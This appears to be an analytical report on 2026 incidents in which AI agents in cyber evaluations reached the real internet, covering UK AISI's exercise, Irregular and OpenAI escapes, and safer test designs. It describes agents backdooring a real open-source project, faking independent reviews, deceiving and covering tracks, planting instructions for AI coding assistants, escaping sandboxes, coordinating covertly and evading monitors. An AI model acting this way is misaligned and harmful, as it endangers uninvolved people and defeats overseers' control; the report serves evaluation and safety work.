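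Copied answers raise a score, whereas knowledge of the evaluator could raise or lower it, so its effect is harder to correct for. A search for the evaluator's name would appear in the transcript, but what the agent concluded from it might not. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so an agent's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

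Information can also travel the other way. If an agent posts details of the task in public, later agents can find them.

### Runs that affect one another

Evaluators repeat a task because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. That count is a useful estimate of its success rate only if no attempt affected another. With live internet access, one attempt can affect later ones. In AISI's July 2026 exercise, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

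An example, again with invented numbers, shows how far this could distort a score. Suppose an agent working alone has a 10% chance of solving a task. Ten agents attempt it one after another, and the first to succeed posts the solution where all the later ones find it. The agent in position *i* then succeeds if at least one of the first *i* agents would have succeeded alone, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^*i*. These probabilities add up to an average of 4.1 successes across the ten agents, so the measured success rate would be about 41%, although the agent's real rate is 10%.

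The score would also depend heavily on luck. In one test out of ten, the first agent would succeed and all ten would get the task right. If the runs were independent, all ten would succeed only once in ten billion tests.

Even weaker influence between agents can make an evaluator too confident in the score. For *n* independent runs with a success rate of *p*, the standard error, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 runs and a success rate of 40%, it is about 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 10 points either way.

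If the runs fall into groups of *m* whose results tend to agree, statisticians divide the number of runs, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ to estimate how many independent runs would give the same information. Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is 0 when runs in the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 when they always agree. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.3, the 100 runs contain as much information as about 27 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 18 points either way. Adding more runs to each group helps very little, because ten groups of any size contain no more information than about 33 independent runs.

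Even with a wider margin of error, the score itself may be too high because later agents had help from earlier ones, or too low because a website blocked the evaluator's address after one agent made too many requests. When several models take the test at once, a weaker model may succeed by using material that a stronger one left behind, which makes the two look more alike than they are. If the evaluator can tell when an agent first posted something useful, the runs that finished before then are still usable, because that material could not have affected them.

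## What happened when UK AISI gave agents open internet access?

The AISI exercise in which agents used one another's accounts began on 25 July 2026 as a comparison of an established cyber range with a new one. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. By 28 July, agents in ten of those runs had taken out-of-scope actions on the live internet, and one agent had spent about 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though people outside AISI deserve much of the credit for that.

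According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the seven models, the prompt told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. It listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But it contained no rules about how to use the internet connection, which AISI had opened so that agents could download tools.

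### Ten runs out of 122

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic sells only to selected customers for cybersecurity work, accounted for almost all of the out-of-scope actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of nine runs. AISI cautions that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from one agent's sustained effort. The number of runs is therefore a better measure of how widespread the behaviour was.

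Even the per-run rates are uncertain. If the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and under 1% to about 15% for Sol. The zero count for the other five models would still be consistent with a combined rate of up to 8%.

The runs were not independent, however. One Mythos 5 agent published its GitHub login details so that other agents could use them, and later left instructions on how to coordinate, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Sol used a GitHub access token that an agent from another lab had left in public. Some of Sol's actions therefore depended on what another lab's model had done first, and some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may have influenced one another in the same way.

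The models may also have faced different conditions. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI did not present the split between Mythos 5 and Sol as a comparison, and that its report does not establish that the conditions matched. Dividing by the number of runs doesn't correct for this, because one model might have had, for example, more attempts at the harder range or more runs with a faulty prompt.

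### An attack on the wrong people

The most serious case began when a Mythos 5 agent mistook two developers with no connection to AISI or the test for part of the exercise. The agent searched GitHub for words connected with the range's fictional setting and found the first developer's project, whose name matched one of them. That led it to the second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's DNS cache, a record of domain names its machine had recently looked up.

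The agent settled on a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target will later install. It planned to hide malicious code in one developer's project, wait for a machine inside the range to install the update automatically, and then take control of it. The Hacker News judged this reasoning "wrong at every link". Even if the agent had been right about the range, the plan would have put uninvolved people at risk. If the project had accepted the code, the code would have compromised anyone developing the software and, after a release, anyone who downloaded the installer.

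The agent submitted the malicious code together with a working bug fix. It then used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and thanked that account for its independent verification. It emailed both developers under invented names and sent them five file transfers, two containing malicious code and three urging them to accept the change. It also hid instructions meant for AI coding assistants in a GitHub bug report.

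An outsider warned the maintainer (the person who decides which changes a project accepts) that the code was malicious. The agent denied the accusation, rewrote the project's change history to remove the evidence, and replaced the malicious code with a new version. It tried three versions in total, but the maintainer rejected the change. SC Media identified the outsider as Sinan Can Demir and the project as myNetwork, which AISI had not named.

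A diagram in the technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, shows some of the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to wait a few minutes before commenting from its second account "so it reads as independent feedback". Whatever it believed about the maintainer, it was working out what he would infer from the comment's timing and trying to mislead him.

The other cases were less serious. Sol registered accounts with six providers of domain-name or tunnelling services, which help outside computers find and reach a private machine. It got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, in the process. It then made a server in its own sandbox reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code for a known weakness in software on the range. Four Mythos 5 runs also exposed attack tools to the internet. Sol was still trying to break into the practice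 network, but AISI counted its use of real companies' services as out of scope because they lay outside the range and Sol didn't need them to complete the task.

### Three days to notice, one hour to stop

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had submitted. They stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

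The response was quick, but the out-of-scope activity had begun on 25 July. AISI caught it through general network security, after an agent had used a service that stands out. An agent that contacted GitHub only through the ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer, since AISI expected its agents to use the internet. Staff then searched for other cases with automated transcript scans and expert review.

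AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. It told OpenAI about Sol's part on 3 August, six days after stopping the runs and one day before it published its report.

The people the agent targeted limited the damage by being careful. The maintainer refused the code despite the fake endorsement, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. According to the diagram on Willison's blog, the agent briefly gained access to that person's sandbox, which means it managed to run code on an outsider's system. The attempts therefore came closer to causing harm than AISI's description of them as "unsuccessful" might suggest.

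By luck, Sol's server could not work as an attack because it used a network port that no real system would have queried. AISI acknowledges that the margin for avoiding harm was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Its virtual machines protected its own systems but not people on GitHub.

### Why the agents went out of scope

AISI attributes the behaviour to agents persistently pursuing the task, and names several features of the test that contributed. Some of these explanations have better evidence than others.

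The task was hard, and in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI says the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain why agents went out of scope, because in some runs they did so even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

The missing rules about internet use were probably more important, judging from AISI's follow-up investigation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. On long tasks, a harness periodically replaces the agent's earlier work with a summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers edited the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and let Mythos 5 continue from there. Another program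 simulated the results of the agent's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

In some versions, the researchers added evidence that the agent was on the live internet and that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even with 16 such additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 attempts.

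Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find those three attempts concerning. But the drop from every attempt to 12% suggests that a clear prohibition would have prevented much of the harm AISI risked. Evidence about the victim did not produce a similar drop. The test differed slightly from putting a rule in the original prompt, as evaluators normally would. An agent might follow a rule more reliably if it had the rule from the start, or it might stop following it during a long task.

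AISI also had no monitor designed to watch the runs as they happened. Anthropic has said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But after a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate. Detection therefore depends on what a monitor looks for. One that checks actions could see an agent submit code to a public project, whatever reason the agent gives.

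The last cause was that AISI was slow to revisit its earlier judgement that the risk of open access was acceptable. Two disclosures on 21 July, four days before the runs began, gave it new reasons to do so, and it had time to postpone the runs, though little time to redesign them. AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face.

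### What the agent believed about its victims

The agent contradicted itself about whether its actions were real. At one point it wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

If the agent attacked by mistake, that would be easier to fix than if it didn't care about the victim, because a test designer could label real systems more clearly or give the agent a way to check. The replays suggest that these fixes would not have been enough for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues sometimes stopped the task and asked the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person. With about four pieces of added evidence, it usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it attacked when the researchers instead let it continue the task from the same point.

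Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from the project's file of instructions for Claude that the maintainer was himself an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors were random, some would have supported the idea that he was real. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

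This diagnosis is uncertain because it relies on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check. The gap between answers and actions appeared in six of the seven models they tested this way, although for some it depended on how the researchers worded the question.

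Mythos 5 attacked when it said the target was simulated, and it also attacked in situations where, if asked, it said the target was real. Whatever the psychology behind the attacks, the model's ability to tell the two apart therefore gave outsiders little protection. AISI (2026) now maintains that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### Whether anyone should have been surprised

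Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had left the network open and switched off the misuse filters. AISI agrees that its design partly enabled the behaviour, which it calls "possible, sustained, and new", but says it did not anticipate how far the agents would go. Willison's point explains how the agents could reach strangers, but AISI is more concerned that one of them spent over a day deceiving people without being told to.

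The set-up cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI found no out-of-scope actions in the other 112 runs, which also had open access. That comparison is rough because the ranges and prompts differed. Järviniemi and colleagues made a better one by running eight models through the same 100 simulated scenarios, all with misuse filters off. Each scenario gave the model a target it was allowed to attack and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

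| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These scenarios deliberately resembled the incident, so the 60% figure isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack strangers in an ordinary hacking test. But the set-up alone can't explain such large differences between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic found a similar contrast in its own replays, where Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

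The low figures are less reassuring because Anthropic's newer models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, and may have behaved better as a result. OpenAI's Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might be more careful if it believed it was using the real internet.

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 usually gave the same reason when they held back. In one simulated run, Mythos 5 dropped the plan after it failed to get an email address or a GitHub account. Open internet access removes some of these obstacles, so a model that holds back in a restricted test may act differently without the restrictions.

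It is hard to tell whether the behaviour was new, because AISI's earlier cyber tests also gave agents open internet access and similar behaviour could have gone unnoticed. AISI therefore began auditing its past evaluations and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by the time iTnews covered the incident.

This incident is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, although the law firm Pinsent Masons says a few commentators wondered whether the incidents were meant to show off the developers' powerful new tools. AISI doesn't sell the models and describes its own mistakes at length in its report, and an outsider had publicly identified the malicious code about a week before the report came out.

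Still, the detailed analyses so far come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model. They shared findings as they worked, and each has an interest in how people divide the blame between the test and the model. AISI said in August that it intended METR to carry out an independent review. In the follow-up investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was still sharing transcripts and access with METR for this review, so METR had yet to reach its conclusions. METR also signed an agreement with Anthropic for an investigation of at least eight weeks, but that investigation covers the incidents in Anthropic's own evaluations.

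## What happened when agents that were meant to be offline reached the internet?

Unlike AISI's exercise, the tests at Irregular and OpenAI were meant to be offline. The agents reached the internet anyway, through an open connection at Irregular and by breaking out at OpenAI. So an evaluator who denies internet access still has to check that the agent can't reach the internet.

### Four incidents at Irregular

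The six runs that Anthropic found in July involved three models, with Claude Opus 4.7 accounting for four of them. Its task was to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. When it failed, it searched more widely and came across a real company with almost the same name. It broke in and downloaded user records, and in the most aggressive run it also deleted an account. Anthropic says the model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this did not lead it to stop in any of them. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

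Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It was trying to reach a fictional company whose staff instructions named a package that did not exist, so it created one under that name. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security firms' scanners, installed the package, and the model used credentials from one firm to enter a live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because its machine's clock showed the year 2026. When the scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

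When an unreleased research model's target machine shut down automatically in the middle of a task, the model looked for its target elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's system. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and had wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack.

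In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into an outsider's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information. It seems to have assumed that the machine was part of the exercise, and it never asked whether it had permission to attack.

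The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed the break-ins either. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a letter whether anyone had collected the network logs of these tests and whose job it was to read them. Those logs could have shown that a supposedly offline machine was connecting to outside addresses, regardless of what the agent believed about those addresses.

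Other developers' models also reached the internet through Irregular's environment. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. Irregular says models from several customers attacked the same domain. This may explain why Opus 4.7 found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" on the company's system. Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created them.

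Kumari also lists an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark among the cases that exposed weak access controls in testing. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR examined internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a May 2026 report and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some escapes from sandboxes. That total includes incidents involving agents at work inside the companies, and behaviour much milder than hacking outsiders. METR's own tests may have been better contained, since an initial scan found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders during them (METR, 2026).

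### Why six in 141,006 is not a rate of misconduct

Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is less reassuring than it sounds because the larger number counts all runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The total doesn't show in how many of them Claude found a connection and came across a real system it could attack. An agent that captured the flag inside the practice network never had to decide what to do about someone else's server.

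Anthropic has not published how many of the runs had a working connection, or in how many of those the agent discovered real systems. If the numbers were, hypothetically, 2,000 and 60, six break-ins would be 0.3% of the connected runs and 10% of the runs in which the agent had an opportunity. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, dates and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. In AISI's exercise, where every agent had access, Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs.

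The number of known break-ins also depends on how thoroughly someone searches. Anthropic's first review, which relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, missed a set of runs that had internet access. The company found these runs, including the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases of similar severity. Dividing the seven known runs by 481 million would make the behaviour look about 3,000 times rarer than the July figures did, simply because Anthropic had searched more files.

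Irregular and Anthropic counted different things, though their numbers seem to agree. Irregular estimated fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, counting incidents in its most complex tests across several customers. Anthropic counted runs of its own models, and four of its six runs belonged to a single incident. Neither figure measures how often an agent attacks outsiders once it has a live connection.

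The figures are more useful for planning how to monitor tests. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 141,006 runs, reviewers would have to sort through about 1,400 false alarms to find six real cases. Irregular notes that the problem is harder in hacking tests, where most of what an agent legitimately does looks like an attack.

### Disagreements about the cause

Anthropic, Irregular and OpenAI agree that the internet connection was a mistake, but they disagree about what else went wrong. Irregular traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and an employee's failure to notice that a fictional company's name matched a real domain. Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three original incidents, and the fourth took place in another challenge.

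Irregular's explanation fits the attacks on the company with the matching name, which are the main subject of its post. It can't explain the package on PyPI or the research model that scanned its target's neighbours. All four incidents involved an open internet connection, so a better check on names would have left most of the problem unsolved.

The companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the models attacked the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions". Anthropic says its prompts identified a target machine but set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Both descriptions can be true, because the models were told neither to attack the real company nor to leave it alone. In July, Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

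Irregular's view is that the incident revealed nothing notable about the models' capabilities or behaviour. The website's poor security supports only the claim about capabilities, because how easily a model can break in doesn't settle whether it should have tried. Anthropic's later experiments found large differences between models in whether they would try. OpenAI took a middle position in August, blaming the combination of test configurations and the growing abilities of recent models.

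### False statements and instructions

The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but the connection was open, and the false statement distorted how the models interpreted what they found. When a website loads despite such a prompt, either the prompt is wrong or the website is fake. A model that trusts the prompt will conclude that the website is fake and may treat its owner as part of the test.

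Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The instruction still applies when a misconfigured network makes the second statement false. A model that discovers a connection then has a reason to stop, and a reviewer who sees it contact an outside server knows that it has broken a rule.

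Anthropic's September assessment gives some support to this advice. The researchers took the transcript of an attack by Opus 4.7, edited what the model had seen, and let it continue from there. They compared the effect of evidence that the company was real with the effect of evidence that the model had no permission to attack it.

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system |
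|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the remaining activity in the 23% was reading pages or data. Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, so more proof of that changed little. It had also assumed it was allowed to attack, and the notice and the instruction contradicted that assumption.

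Mythos 5 was more likely to stop when it had just been reminded of the task's limits. In replays of its run, which originally lasted nearly 1,900 actions, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Like AISI's replays, these added the rule in the middle of an attack, so they don't show how well it would work in the original prompt.

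Telling the agent bluntly and truthfully that a system is real can also help. When the researchers added a line saying that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded its package there, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. An evaluator can therefore tell the agent both what it may do and what is real, provided that someone has checked what is real.

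### Anthropic changes its explanation

In its July post, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that its models had been wrong about their situation but had otherwise done what the task asked. It was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself. The company also wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from that position, according to a list of criticisms of the company reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

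By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming two alignment problems as well as poor operational security. One was motivated reasoning, which Anthropic also calls biased reasoning and which AISI's researchers later diagnosed too. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The September assessment kept both diagnoses and admitted that the July post had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

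The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results from the original run, one at a time and without the surrounding story. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the original run, the model clearly labeled the evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but rarely did so while it had a task to complete there.

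The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero, even though it had seen more of the real internet by then. Telling the model that its answer was a private note that its operators would not read raised the average rate of acknowledgement from 13% to 27%.

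Changing the model's stated beliefs had little effect on its behaviour. Adding signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, about as often as it did without those signs. If the July explanation had been complete, the model should have attacked less often when it suspected the target was real.

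The experiments also undermined Anthropic's encouraging example from July, in which the research model recognised a real company and stopped. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped eventually, but the original outcome looks lucky. The same model behaved much better after researchers added a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, and abandoned the task every time within four turns of losing its target.

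Anthropic discusses the weaknesses of these methods at length. Small changes in the wording of a question altered the models' answers, and other AI models graded most of the results. Tools for inspecting Mythos 5's internal activity found hints of doubts it had not expressed, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive by themselves. The comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts are more reliable than any single percentage, because the same grader judged both.

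To test more models, Anthropic built simulated hacking tasks that could be solved only by going out of scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively, and only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

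Anthropic found no single cause in its training, but it now says it made a mistake by leaving out tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with these tasks and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic released it. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model.

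The September assessment does not cover the AISI runs, which Anthropic assessed separately in October. One of its main reassurances is that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence in the Irregular incidents, but Mythos 5 did both in AISI's exercise. The assessment's conclusion that the models' misconduct stayed within a narrow scope therefore applies only to the four Irregular incidents, not to everything the models might do.

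Under its agreement to investigate the Irregular incidents, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff members now have access comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors and can publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions.

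METR does not appear to have published its findings on the hacking incidents yet, but it has published other work on Anthropic that is easy to confuse with that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. A METR report of 5 November covered how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the investigation.

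### The escape to Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents, which had no open internet connection, got out through a supporting service on the edge of the sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face. Checking beforehand that ordinary web requests failed would not have revealed this route. Sandboxes usually need some outside services to function, and a capable agent can attack those services.

Accounts differ on why the agents broke in. The Decoder, summarising OpenAI's early account, reported that they did it to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's review of the incident in late August found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. It also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, after exchanging messages that their isolation was supposed to prevent.

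Rewording the prompt would probably have helped less here than at Irregular, because these agents had to get past a barrier before they could reach anyone. A model's willingness to do that may depend partly on its training. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the attack, and none of the eight production models it tested attacked the imitation Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. The simulation used easy vulnerabilities to measure willingness rather than skill, so it doesn't show which models could escape from a well-built sandbox.

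In a broader set of simulated coding tasks that the models could not complete without probing or crossing the sandbox's boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in none, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. The behaviour is therefore not new or limited to the most capable models. Anthropic also looked for real escapes in recent internal evaluations that used its sandbox tooling. It found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside systems, but some had exploited configuration errors.

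According to Casar's letter, which cites OpenAI's own report, an internal team noticed unauthorised communication among the models in late May, more than a month before the attack, but nobody escalated it.

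## What can replace open internet access?

Internet access serves four needs, but only one of them, observing an agent with real people and services, inherently requires the live internet. Substitutes for the other three range from a disk full of software to a live connection on which a person approves the agent's actions. More closed substitutes protect outsiders better, but they require the evaluator to predict more of what the agent will need.

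### Tools and packages prepared in advance

The simplest substitute is to install the tools before the run. The evaluator saves a copy of a machine's disk with common attack tools and manuals on it, and every run starts from that copy. If the isolation holds, the agent can't contact outsiders or look up the answers, and its resources stay the same from run to run. Preparing the disk takes little effort, but checking failed runs for missing tools takes time.

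A local package registry gives the agent more choice. The evaluator copies all or part of a registry such as PyPI to a server beside the sandbox, and the agent can install any of the copied packages with the usual commands. If the local registry also accepts uploads, an agent that publishes a malicious package, as Claude Mythos 5 did, can affect only the test environment.

A complete copy of a package repository needs storage and regular updates, but it works without an outside connection during the run. A caching proxy is smaller and more current because it downloads a package when an agent first requests it and then keeps it, but the proxy itself needs internet access. OpenAI gave some of its offline sandboxes access to a package service called Artifactory, and its agents escaped in July through a package proxy of this kind.

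Running agents in separate sandboxes on one machine does not guarantee independent runs, because agents can also get messages out of a sandbox through the shared hardware. ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, an Israeli news report from October, describes a test in which OpenAI asked agents to defeat its defences. One agent sent a message to another in a separate sandbox on the same hardware by alternately writing data and pausing, while the other measured the changes in response time. The researchers had asked for this and in most such tests had suggested a channel or method, so the result doesn't show that agents would do it unprompted.

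Physically separating data centres from the internet would be safer still. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said this would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would be worth it. OpenAI chose a less drastic form of isolation, but said in August that its new security standards had still required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

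### A stored copy of the web

Manuals and packages don't help when an agent needs to search, but the evaluator can download many web pages, index them, and limit the agent's search tool to that collection. The agent can find recent information if the pages are recent enough, and it still has to choose its searches and judge the results. It cannot post anything or attack a live site through the stored pages.

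An offline search may lack a page the agent needs. OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a similar tool and warns on its help page that the tool may fail to open an address if the page hasn't been stored. OpenAI suggests uploading the missing source, and an evaluator could likewise add the page and rerun the task. OpenAI also advises against using the tool for work that needs real-time information or audit-grade evidence.

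In the *UniACE* comparisons, stored pages raised scores by 7 to 38 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also found that, in most runs, stored pages greatly reduced the amount of text the model had to read and the time it took.

| Benchmark | Model | Input tokens per task, live | Input tokens per task, stored | Seconds per task, live | Seconds per task, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 126,900 | 16,900 | 42.8 | 1.7 |
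| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66,200 | 36,800 | 82.9 | 40.6 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama 3.1 70B | 141,500 | 51,700 | 729.1 | 290.7 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o mini | 181,300 | 184,400 | 376.6 | 398.1 |

GPT-4o mini gained the most points from the stored pages but saved no tokens or time, so more efficient reading can't explain its improvement. The use of the benchmarks' own reference sources might explain it.

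Building a collection that way works when a benchmark lists its sources. A hacking task that leaves the method to the agent has no such list, so the evaluator would need a far larger collection, which might include published solutions. These solutions are easier to handle in a stored collection than on the live web, because the evaluator can find and delete them once, and nobody will add new ones during the test.

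An agent that can't look up what it needs may also have a reason to seek a way out of its sandbox. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training was trying to identify a person from biographical details and clues in the person's writing. According to ynet, it couldn't find the answer with its search tool, and OpenAI's controls blocked its attempts to use other search engines. The model then found a misconfigured part of the DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to question an outside chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France to check that the route worked. The model was working on an ordinary research question, and nobody had asked it to test the sandbox's security.

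### Simulated websites and services

Cached pages can't check a password or answer an email, so OpenAI combines them with simulated internet environments, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. An evaluator can create these environments by running real software on private servers or by having a language model generate a service's responses.

Real software is better for measuring ability. On a private code-hosting site or mail server, an attack works only if the software has the weakness the agent is trying to exploit. The evaluator has to build and maintain each service, fill it with believable content and script its simulated users. If there is any chance the network is open, the evaluator also has to check that the fictional companies' names aren't registered as real domains. Irregular now recommends repeating that check before each run,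 because someone may register one of the names after the test is built.

When a language model plays the service, the harness sends it each of the agent's commands, and it writes what a real computer might have returned. It can also play a colleague or a customer. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri runs tests like this over many turns. A new scenario needs only a written description, so this method takes far less work to set up, and nothing the agent does reaches a real system. But the model playing the service also determines whether an attack succeeds, so a successful attack is poor evidence of hacking skill, and these simulations are better suited to propensity tests.

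### What Anthropic's re-creations reproduced

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic used simulations to find out whether its models would repeat what had happened. In one set of tests, which Anthropic described in August, another language model simulated every tool call. The version of Claude that the company had trained on cheating tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems.

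For its September assessment, Anthropic used a more elaborate internal version of Petri, in which an AI auditor builds the scenario. Eight models attempted the hacking and coding tasks that had no legitimate solution.

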